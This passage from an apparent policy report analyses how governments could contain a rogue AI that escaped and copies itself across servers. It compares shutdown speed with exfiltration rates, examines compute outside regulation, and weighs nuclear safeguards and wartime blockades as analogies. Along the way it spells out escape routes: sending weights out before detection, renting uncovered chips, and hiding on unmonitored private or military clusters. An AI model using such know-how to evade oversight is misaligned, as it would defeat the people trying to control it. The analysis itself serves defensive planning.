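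The players suggested measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defenses of important systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. But they thought the government had little ability to shut down selected systems. They didn't know which were most at risk or how to reach all the companies involved, and some of those companies would be foreign.

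Four games can't show how a real government would behave. The scenario also began after the AI had spread, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that point. The exercise is more useful for identifying what players found missing. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found a related gap in companies' safety plans, which had no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. If governments and companies agreed on such thresholds in advance, they would have less to argue about while the AI was copying itself.

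### Whether shutdown can beat copying

A shutdown prevents an escape if people finish it before the AI has a working copy somewhere else:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the machines < time to set up a copy elsewhere*

OpenAI's 35 seconds covers only the last part of the left side. Under its August procedure, the alert and the staff's decision could take an hour. The table shows how much data could leave during different delays. The times for court orders are guesses.

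| Delay | Example | Data sent at 1 gigabit a second | Data sent at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | OpenAI's halt after a decision | 4 GB | 0.04 GB |
| 1 hour | Alert plus a decision by staff | 450 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 1 day | A very fast court order | 10,800 GB | 108 GB |
| 1 week | A slower court order | 75,600 GB | 756 GB |

Without a strict limit on outgoing data, an AI could send out nearly all of a 4-bit copy of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 in an hour. At 10 megabits a second, the full copy would take almost five days. The limit therefore helps defenders more than a faster off switch would, because it gives them time to investigate when they are unsure. An off switch is also less useful if nobody notices the copying, and a competent AI would start sending data before it did anything else suspicious.

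The AI also needs a suitable server to run the file on. If it had already rented or hijacked one, it could start a copy soon after the last piece of the file arrived. Under easy conditions, Palisade's agents took about 50 minutes for each jump to another machine.

*Can't we just unplug it?* says that shutting down data centers faster is perhaps "a minor palliative" against an AI whose abilities grow suddenly. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI* is somewhat more hopeful about early systems, which may be dangerous but still have exploitable weaknesses, such as poor long-term planning. METR's finding that agents were bad at hiding supports the second view, at least for the models of early 2026.

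Even after a rogue AI escapes, each shutdown reduces its computing power. Closing the developer's servers could cut it from thousands of chips to the few dozen it had rented. The remaining copies may be running on servers in different countries, with different owners, and investigators have to find each server before they can ask anyone to turn it off. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting machines down is unlikely to work against an AI that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

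The faster the AI spreads, the more each day of delay matters. At Zhou and Freeman's rate for household devices, the number of copies doubles every three days, so one day adds about a quarter. Defenders would have to shut down more than half of the copies every three days to shrink the population. Suppose the AI has 125 servers and a coordinated operation turns off 95 percent of them in one night. About six would be left, and if they kept doubling at the same rate, the AI would be back to 125 in 13 days.

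## Countries and data centers that the rules do not reach

If police in many countries shut down 95 percent of a rogue AI's servers in one night, most of the remaining servers will be in countries that didn't take part. How far the AI could recover depends on how many chips those countries have and whether anyone can persuade their governments to act.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that the United States has 72 percent of AI computing power and China has 10 percent. If those shares hold for the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 14 million were in the United States, 2 million in China and 3.6 million everywhere else.

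The American share of global AI compute is still growing. The United States accounted for 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. Estimates for China may be too low, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because little information about them is public.

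The European Union has less than 5 percent, according to a chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). There seems to be no reliable figure for the Gulf states or Southeast Asia, but the Gulf is building quickly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that one site in Abu Dhabi will have about 253,000 H100 equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by early 2028, which is as much as all of China had at the end of 2025.

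More compute may end up outside the three biggest regions. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts announced plans for almost 24 gigawatts of data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, compared with the 21 gigawatts it projects for Europe by 2031. Many of these plans will probably be delayed. But the Carnegie Endowment warns that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit building in the United States, and American companies are considering moving some of their computing abroad, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*.

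A data center's location doesn't determine who controls it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activity on a country's territory from activity by companies based there, and note that neither gives the government control by itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that many large systems can be used remotely from anywhere. American companies own data centers in many countries, so the US government could get some foreign servers switched off by contacting their owners. If the owner won't help, only the local government can send someone into the building.

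### Which rules apply where

The table covers the rules that would matter most for a rogue AI.

| Place | Share of compute | Limits on chip exports | Identity checks on cloud customers | Duty to report AI incidents | Security rules for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Yes | For some overseas data centers, mostly none at home | California now, New York and Illinois from 2027 | Large developers publish their own plans under state laws |
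| China | 10% | Mainly on materials | Yes, under real-name rules | Under general cybersecurity rules | Under general cybersecurity rules |
| European Union | Under 5% | Yes, including Dutch limits on chipmaking machines | Apparently none for rented chips | For the most capable models | For the most capable models |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | No reliable figure | Mostly through American licenses | Mostly through American licenses | None apparent | Mostly through American licenses |
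| Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | No reliable figure | Permits in Malaysia, strong controls in Singapore, weaker in Thailand | Mostly through American licenses | Mostly general cybersecurity rules | Mostly general cybersecurity rules |

The European duties apply to model developers, so they barely cover a server company that unknowingly hosts an escaped model. An AI looking for a few servers could find a weak spot in nearly every row of the table.

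### Why a small gap is enough

A company that wants to escape its government's rules has to move chips, staff and money, and find a building, a power connection and visas. It usually still wants to sell to customers in its home country, too. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, opened the first building of a data center in Inner Mongolia 20 months after it began clearing the land in October 2023. A rogue AI could send the 525 GB weights file of Mistral Large 4 to a server in another country in 70 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. The server would still need maintenance, but its owner already employs people to do that.

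Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted 15 million H100e in January 2026. If strict rules covered 99 percent of them, 150,000 H100e would remain outside the rules, equivalent to 18,750 servers with eight chips each. Those servers could run about 560,000 Mistral Large 4 agents. At Epoch AI's central ratio, those agents could do the work of more than 2 million people.

A rogue AI couldn't rent all 150,000 chips that the rules don't cover, because they would cost about $300 million a month. With the $10 million a month that the ransomware gang LockBit averaged, it could rent 5,000, or one-thirtieth of them. An AI with that budget would run out of money before it ran out of uncovered chips unless governments covered more than 99.96 percent of the 15 million. With today's stock of about 50 million, they would have to cover 99.99 percent.

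Covering most chips is still useful because it protects the biggest clusters, which an AI would need for a large training run, and leaves investigators with fewer places to search. But a rogue AI probably wouldn't run out of chips just because 90 percent of countries had good rules.

### Governments that refuse the rules

Some governments would reject the rules, perhaps because they are already under sanctions and have little left to lose. North Korea is the obvious candidate. It gets part of its income from hacking, and the FBI blames it for the $1.5 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, so it might want to use a rogue AI that is very good at hacking.

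China, which has far more chips, would probably shut down a rogue AI it found on a rented Chinese server, because it keeps close control of its internet and wouldn't want an uncontrolled system there either. But other countries couldn't check. If China said it had found nothing, they would have to guess whether it had searched properly, or had found the AI and kept it.

Sanctions and export controls are the usual tools against a government that refuses to cooperate. They work slowly, and a host needs only a few servers to keep the AI running.

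### Governments that can't enforce them

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. Enforcing such a rule takes customs officers who can recognize the goods, and export records that match the importing country's. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Most of that trade predates the permit requirement, so the figures can't show whether the requirement works.

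Shared ownership makes enforcement harder. Pacific Forum describes a large Malaysian data center that the local company YTL developed with China's GDS. It uses Nvidia's Blackwell servers, and its customers include Singapore's Sea. If a rogue AI were renting machines there, investigators might need help from people in three countries to find out whose account it was using.

A lack of inspectors is the easiest gap to narrow. A government without them has no reason to protect a rogue AI, and would probably accept help from foreign experts once it believed the warning. A registry, a list of emergency contacts at each data center and a rehearsed procedure for handling foreign requests would cost little compared with the data centers themselves. The help has to be in place beforehand, because an AI that doubles its copies every three days would have about ten times as many after a ten-day delay.

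### Military and private sites

Governments usually exempt their armed forces from the rules they write. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Military clusters are often cut off from the internet, so a rogue AI would have trouble breaking in or copying itself out. However, the armed forces could buy and install a model that turns out to be rogue. The developer's monitoring might not work on a secret network, and the officers in charge might be slow to report a problem to outsiders.

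Identity checks apply when somebody rents chips, so they don't cover private clusters such as the ones SpaceXAI mostly uses. A company that runs its models in its own data center also has no cloud provider watching for strange behavior. The American rule on remote access exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run. This exemption makes sense for trade policy, but a rogue AI could hide on chips that people assume are choosing advertisements.

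Opening military clusters to foreign inspectors isn't realistic. A government could still apply the same rules to itself, with its own inspectors, an inventory of chips, limits on outgoing data and a tested off switch. It could also agree to search its clusters for a particular weights file when another country raised an alarm, though that country would have to trust the answer.

### Chips that China makes itself

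Most of the hardware controls discussed so far depend on Nvidia or the US government's power over exports. Huawei's chips don't run Nvidia's tracking software, and the US government can't order Huawei to build in an expiring license. If Chinese chips became common around the world, no hardware control could work everywhere unless the Chinese government agreed to it.

China is still some way from making AI chips on Nvidia's scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's own output, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory used in AI chips. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips do without it, and most of the rest depend on a foreign stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth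 memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic case, it would reach the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030.

A 4 percent share is tiny in competition between companies but plenty for a rogue AI, since one percent of Huawei's 2026 production is 8,800 H100e. Measuring the chips in H100e also understates how well suited they are to running models. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does half the arithmetic of an H100 but reads its memory about as fast. Six of them with 96 GB each could just barely hold Mistral Large 4, and together they would read memory almost as fast as eight H100s, even though they count as only three H100e.

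Software is a bigger obstacle, especially for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. A rogue AI would also have to adapt its software, but it might do that well, since even a small model in Zhou and Freeman's tests got a copy running on eight of nine kinds of hardware.

Huawei also has large data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips and will reach 141,000 by early 2028. Its current capacity is only 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. A foreign government could not ask a chip supplier to switch the Inner Mongolian site off, because Huawei designed the chips and owns them.

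### What control of chipmaking can do

TSMC, ASML and the three big memory makers give their governments influence over almost every new data center. Nearly all packaging of advanced AI chips also takes place in Taiwan. A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could cut off almost any country from these chips.

Huawei's difficulties are good evidence that cutting off supplies works. Without ASML's best machines, its manufacturer can't print circuits denser than a 5-nanometer process until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC moves ahead. But warning weakens a cutoff. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips.

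A cutoff also doesn't affect chips that a country already has. If the UAE sheltered a rogue AI in 2027 and lost its chip supply, any chips already running in Abu Dhabi would keep working for years. The UAE would lose its future growth, which at the Abu Dhabi site is roughly seven-eighths of the compute planned by early 2028. That gives a country with big AI ambitions a strong reason to cooperate, but not North Korea, which has no such plans.

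There is an awkward trade-off with China. The Council on Foreign Relations argues against looser controls, because 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. That is a serious concern if the aim is to stay ahead of China. If the aim is to keep every chip traceable, though, American chips with tracking software might be better than Chinese chips without it. China may not want the American ones anyway. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*

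### Whether governments would cooperate

The best reason to expect cooperation is that a rogue AI could threaten every government. It might attack any country's networks, and no government could be sure of controlling it. The agreements so far are modest. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which would be very useful if an AI escaped. But the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The United States and China, where about 82 percent of AI compute has gone, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

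Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He can't compel anyone to join. The United States and China talk about AI, but at talks in July Chinese officials reportedly defended their companies' distillation of American models (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and enforcing chip controls more strictly. Neither approach is mainly aimed at rogue AI.

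Governments would also have reasons to keep a rogue AI running. It could offer them stolen secrets, money or help with weapons research. A ruler who houses it on 5,000 chips in a guarded building may feel safe because he can cut the power, but he could easily be wrong if the AI had already hidden a copy elsewhere. Even a government that disliked the AI might wait for others to act, especially if the AI was mostly attacking a rival.

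Whether a government cooperates probably depends more on how much it has to give up than on how frightened it is. A government gives up little by sharing a warning and the fingerprint of a stolen weights file, so rivals might well do that. Switching off servers at a foreign government's request is harder, because the request could be a trick to disrupt a competitor, and proving otherwise might reveal how the requesting government found the AI. Letting foreigners inspect a national data center is harder still. A treaty like MIRI's would require such inspections, and the United States and China seem unlikely to agree to them before a serious incident.

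The country where the AI escaped might be the first to delay the response. Its government and the developer would know most about the system, but admitting the escape would be embarrassing and could expose the developer to lawsuits.

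## The comparison between AI chips and fissile material

Few governments would let foreigners inspect their data centers, but most have let international inspectors into their nuclear plants for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It carried out these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The most dangerous material is fissile, meaning it can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the main examples.

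*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes guarding AI chips much as governments guard fissile material. Under its "compute security" plan, governments would license chip exports, track high-end chips, inspect buyers, and require chips that can be disabled outside their approved location. The plan is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other hostile groups. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence against rival states, with each state expecting the others to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. Neither measure is aimed mainly at an AI that has already escaped.

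Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied whether nuclear inspections could be a model for checking large AI training runs. Baker is cautiously optimistic, provided that researchers find secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and that governments start early with a limited system they can expand. By Baker's rough calculation, inspections would cost at most about as much as nuclear ones, for which the IAEA budgeted about $150 million in 2022. But the calculation covers only data centers used for very large training runs, and a rogue AI can run on one server.

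### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The process has six main steps:

1. **Declaration.** The country reports what material it has and where. Even a false report helps, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove.
2. **Design checks.** Inspectors compare each plant with its floor plans, both during construction and afterwards.
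3. **Measurement.** They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
4. **Seals and cameras.** If a seal is intact and the video shows that nobody touched a container, inspectors don't have to measure its contents again.
5. **Repeat inspections.** Some follow a schedule and others come at random times.
6. **Follow-up.** If the numbers don't match, the IAEA asks for an explanation and may measure again. It can report serious cases to the UN Security Council, where governments decide what to do.

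Suppose a facility stores 1,000 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, and someone wants to steal 8 kg. Emptying four cans is risky because inspectors can quickly weigh every can. Taking 100 grams from each of 80 cans might get past a rough scale. But if inspectors precisely measure 28 cans chosen at random, they have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 80. The IAEA uses 90 percent as its "high" detection probability.

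The 8 kg in this example is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses during manufacturing. The table's significant quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and its detection goals come from the 2001 edition. U-235 is the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

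| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts from it | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% U-235) | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
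| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% U-235) | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Reactor fuel is typically about 4 percent U-235, so 75 kg of U-235 is contained in almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium. The conversion times assume that a country has already built and tested everything else it needs. Such a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts well within the one-month detection goal. Baker also reports criticism that the significant quantities are two to eight times too high.

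### How chips differ from plutonium

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | About 8 kg of plutonium, mostly fixed by physics | Eight H100s to run Mistral Large 4, and fewer each year for the same ability |
| Reuse | A bomb destroys it | A chip can change jobs in seconds and lasts for years |
| Civilian users | About 440 power reactors, plus research sites and fuel plants | Companies, universities and individuals, many renting by the hour |
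| Signature | Radiation, and particles that remain after the work stops | Electricity use and heat, only while running |
| Ease of copying the design | Bomb designs are easy to copy but useless without the material | Weights are easy to copy but useless without chips |
| Speed of misuse | Days to a year | Possibly under an hour |
| Supply | Mines and plants in many countries | A few companies |

The most important difference is probably how the amount needed changes over time. The IAEA's figure for plutonium was 8 kg in both 2001 and 2022. If it had fallen threefold a year, as the compute needed for a given AI ability may be doing, it would have dropped to 33 grams after five years, and nuclear inspectors would have had to worry about laboratory samples.

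*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) draws partly on the nuclear system for its plan to limit training runs. It suggests lowering the limit whenever a new model matches the old best scores with less compute. That could work for training, but a strong model can already run on one server, so there is little room to lower a limit on the hardware used to run it.

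Seals are also much less useful on chips. Plutonium can sit untouched in a sealed can for years, but a chip is useful only when it runs. A seal could show that nobody had moved or opened a server, but a rogue AI can take over the server through the network without breaking the seal.

Another problem with the comparison is that enriching uranium leaves physical traces, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Enrichment scatters tiny particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping a cloth over a surface. The IAEA found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran this way. If a rogue AI used a server last month and then deleted itself, there would be no such particles to collect, and investigators would have to rely on logs the AI might have changed.

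*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the broader objection that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that independent experts can check, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for a treaty about how models behave, though less so for one based on counting chips.

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Nuclear plants handle liquids and powders, so their accounts never balance perfectly, and a thief could hide a small loss within the measurement error. A chip is either in the rack or missing, and it has a serial number. The concentrated supply chain also helps. However, the IAEA warns that a country might replace diverted material with dummies or borrow material from another site during an inspection. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case suggests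 that chip inspectors would face similar tricks.

An AI could copy itself faster than anyone could turn fissile material into bomb parts. The IAEA bases its detection goals partly on how long that conversion takes. An AI in Palisade's tests could set up a copy on another machine in under an hour, so by the same logic somebody would have to check every server about once an hour. Software could do that, but with so many servers, the IAEA's usual ceiling of 5 percent false alarms would allow far too many of them.

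### A rogue AI is already built

Nuclear safeguards are meant to stop a country from building a bomb. The country may have to mine uranium, either enrich it or run a reactor and separate plutonium, and make the metal parts. Each step takes time and gives inspectors or spies another chance to notice. By contrast, a rogue AI's developer has already trained it, so it needs only hardware to run on.

A stolen warhead would be a closer comparison, since guarding the world's uranium mines wouldn't help anyone find it. The IAEA separates safeguards, which use the risk of early detection to deter governments from cheating, from physical security, the guards and locks that protect nuclear sites against theft and sabotage. Each country is responsible for its own physical security. An AI that breaks into a data center is much more like a thief than a cheating government, so physical security is probably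 the better nuclear model for stopping it.

Safeguards do cover one similar situation, which the IAEA calls misuse. An operator could secretly put uranium into an inspected reactor to make plutonium, then remove it before inspectors return. All the declared material would still be there, just as hijacked chips would still be in their racks. But inspectors can look for physical signs of misuse, while a rogue AI's work may look almost the same as a paying customer's.

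An AI is in one respect easier to stop than a stolen warhead, because it needs chips for as long as it runs. A country that has built a bomb can keep it even if its uranium supply ends. If a rogue AI loses its last running server, it can't do anything until someone or something starts another copy.

The nuclear model fits better if the AI tries to train a successor, because a long training run leaves time to find the chips. It also fits if a government collects chips for an AI it is sheltering, since inspectors could compare its declarations with what they find.

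Even so, copying the nuclear system would leave a large gap. The treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) accept safeguards voluntarily, and only at selected sites. A chip treaty that treated the leading AI powers the same way would exempt most chips in the United States and China, the ones a rogue AI would be most likely to use.

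### What nuclear controls have achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten are known to have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while in the NPT. Only North Korea succeeded, after announcing its withdrawal from the treaty. No country is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the NPT's standard safeguards.

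That record is impressive, but safeguards aren't the only reason for it. Many countries never wanted a bomb, and others relied on an ally's. The count would also leave out any program that has stayed secret.

The worst failures of nuclear inspections involved activities that states had not declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to sites that the IAEA was inspecting, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Syria very likely built a secret reactor, but the IAEA did not reach that conclusion until several years after Israel had bombed the site. A chip treaty that inspected only declared data centers would miss secret ones in the same way, and an AI needs a much smaller building than a nuclear program does.

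North Korea shows that detection may not be enough. The IAEA's first inspections under North Korea's safeguards agreement found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

In the 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's weapons program. His network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in 2003, and Libya gave up its program that year. The designs had spread easily, but Libya had not produced material for a bomb. By contrast, an AI that sent its weights to Libya could have started work as soon as it found a suitable server.

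After the failure in Iraq, governments strengthened the system with an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it let inspectors visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice. The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. The protocol has had no known major failure, but Baker describes it as nearly untested. Checks can also take a long time. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol had undeclared material or activities.

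### Whether partial control is worth having

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison altogether. It argues mainly that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium meets that condition, but chips may not, because smugglers already move them and China may learn to make its own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. On this view, export controls can give a country a temporary lead but can't permanently keep a technology from others.

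In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, later the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, objects more generally to relying on compute controls. Ball concedes that American export controls have worked reasonably well against China, but thinks they gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry and will stop working once it does. The controls also grew, within about two years, from restrictions on a narrow range of products into a plan to regulate large data centers and advanced chips around the world.

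Ball is even more skeptical of chips that monitor what they run, because such a chip would have a security flaw required by law and could push users toward an underground market or toward running models on their own computers. These are good reasons to keep controls narrow, but Ball didn't write them with a rogue AI in mind. Rogue AI isn't Ball's main concern, according to the summary of Ball's September 2025 interview with Wiblin. Someone who thinks an escape is likely would reasonably accept greater drawbacks to prepare for one.

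The usual reply to critics is that nuclear controls were never complete either, yet still helped delay the spread of nuclear weapons by decades. AI Frontiers may strengthen this reply by pointing out that nuclear weapons are close to all-or-nothing, since a single old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. If so, partial control of chips could help more than partial control of plutonium, because every chip a rogue AI can't get leaves it somewhat weaker.

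However, the delay would probably be much shorter. Physics and engineering determine how hard it is to make eight kilograms of plutonium from natural uranium, and a country that doesn't have it gains little by waiting. An AI limited to a few chips can wait for better methods, or find them itself. Governments have also been slow to repair the nuclear system. They took six years after the discovery in Iraq to agree on the text of the Additional Protocol, and many countries still haven't adopted it.

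## What blockades, sanctions and supply attacks have achieved

Governments have tried to cut off their opponents' supplies of food, fuel, metals and money far more often than their supplies of plutonium. Many of these attempts failed because the opponent learned to manage with less. A rogue AI might do the same by finding methods that need fewer chips, so it helps to know when past opponents could no longer manage with less.

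### Why few goods are indispensable

Britain depended heavily on imported food but got through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), which VoxEU summarizes, the economist Mancur Olson attributed this to substitution. A rich country uses any good for many purposes, some vital and some trivial. When supplies fall, people give up the trivial uses first and switch to other goods where they can. A blockade that stops half of a country's food imports therefore mostly removes the food it needs least.

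Before the Second World War, Britain got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942 it was importing food at half the rate of the war's first months, and British farms made up only part of the loss. Yet calorie intake per person barely changed, and the government never rationed bread during the war.

Olson criticized military planners for assuming that industries use their inputs in fixed proportions. If that were true, destroying half of a country's ball bearings would halve its production of everything that contained them. In Whitfill and Wu's equation for AI research, fixed proportions mean that σ is zero and extra thinking can't replace missing experiments.

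But Olson thought supply attacks could still be useful. Substitution works best when a country is rich enough to have many unimportant uses of a good that it can give up, and when enough of the good still gets through for the vital uses.

### Nitrates and the blockade of Germany

In 1914 the British navy cut Germany off from Chile, its main source of the nitrates used in explosives. But BASF had been using the Haber-Bosch process to make ammonia commercially from nitrogen in the air for about a year, and by 1915 it was also turning the ammonia into nitric acid for explosives on a large scale. The army still had explosives, but farms went short of fertilizer, which worsened the hunger the blockade was already causing.

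The political scientist Robert Pape cites an estimate that the blockade cost Germany 7.1 percent of its national output. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he considers it a partial success because it weakened the army and so contributed to Germany's defeat, but a failure in its other aim of making the German people force their government to surrender. The government gave up only when it saw that its military position was hopeless.

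### Ball bearings and fuel

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), a reprint of a 1945 government study, compares several attempts to halt production in German industries by bombing. About half of Germany's ball bearings were made around the town of Schweinfurt. Two hundred American bombers attacked it on August 17, 1943, and in September the factories there produced only 35 percent as much as before. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October. They couldn't sustain such losses, so they didn't attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

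Germany used the time to spread bearing production over more sites, redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearings, and draw on large stocks. The bombs had also damaged buildings much more than machines. By the autumn of 1944, bearing production was back to its level before the raids, and the survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

The attacks on fuel, which began in May 1944, were far more successful. Germany's synthetic oil plants had been making 316,000 tons of fuel a month, but their output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 people to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants, and they often restarted production within days, but the Allies kept bombing them. The table shows what happened at Leuna, the largest plant.

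| Attacks in 1944 | Time until production restarted | Output the plant then reached |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | About 10 days | Partial production |
| May 28 | 6 days | 75% of capacity |
| July 7 | 2 days | 53% |
| July 20 | 3 days | 35% |
| Seven between July 28 and October 7 | 7 days after the last attack | 28% |

The repairs were fast, but each one restored less output than the one before. Leuna averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Keeping output that low took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, one and a half times the tonnage the Allies dropped on the entire ball-bearing industry.

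Germany used up its fuel reserves in about six months. It cut pilot training, and its December offensive in the west depended on capturing Allied fuel. Early in 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks against the Russians at the Vistula, but the tanks ran out of gasoline and the Russians overran them.

The oil plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, so the bombing reduced nitrogen production from 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000. Germany protected its explosives production by diverting nitrogen from farming, as Olson's theory would predict. By the end of 1944, farming had little nitrogen left to divert, and factories were filling shells partly with rock salt.

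The Leuna plant opened in 1917 to make ammonia, a substitute for the Chilean nitrates that the British blockade had cut off. By the Second World War, it was one of a small group of large, complex plants that Germany could neither hide nor easily disperse. A rogue AI that replaced rented chips with one big cluster of its own would take a similar risk by relying on a site that is hard to hide or disperse.

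Attackers don't have to destroy every input. Germany accepted 39,807 new aircraft in 1944, more than twice as many as in 1942, despite heavy raids on the factories, but the planes were of little use without enough fuel and experienced pilots. Extra copies of an escaped AI would likewise be of little use without chips to run on.

### Why counts of successful sanctions differ

The best-known count of economic sanctions is a database by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They score each case from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count a product of at least 9 as a success. A case can therefore count as a success if sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the government only partly achieved.

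By this standard, 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 were successes. Pape reviewed all 40 and accepted only five as successes, about 4 percent of the 115. Military force or the threat of it, including several coups, had decided 18 of the others. In eight, the target had made no meaningful concession. Six were really trade disputes, and the evidence for three was unclear.

Much of the disagreement is about how to treat sanctions that accompany force. Rhodesia's white government lasted for ten years with little economic damage from sanctions, then sought a settlement as a guerrilla war turned against it. Hufbauer and his colleagues counted this as a success for sanctions, but Pape attributed it to the war because he credits sanctions only when they are the most credible explanation.

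Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues later expanded the database to 204 observations in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) and again found a success rate of 34 percent. They agree that sanctions often can't achieve a goal alone, but call the claim that they never work "demonstrably wrong". CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, reported that the consensus among researchers was a success rate of about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, and about 20 percent for most narrowly targeted ones.

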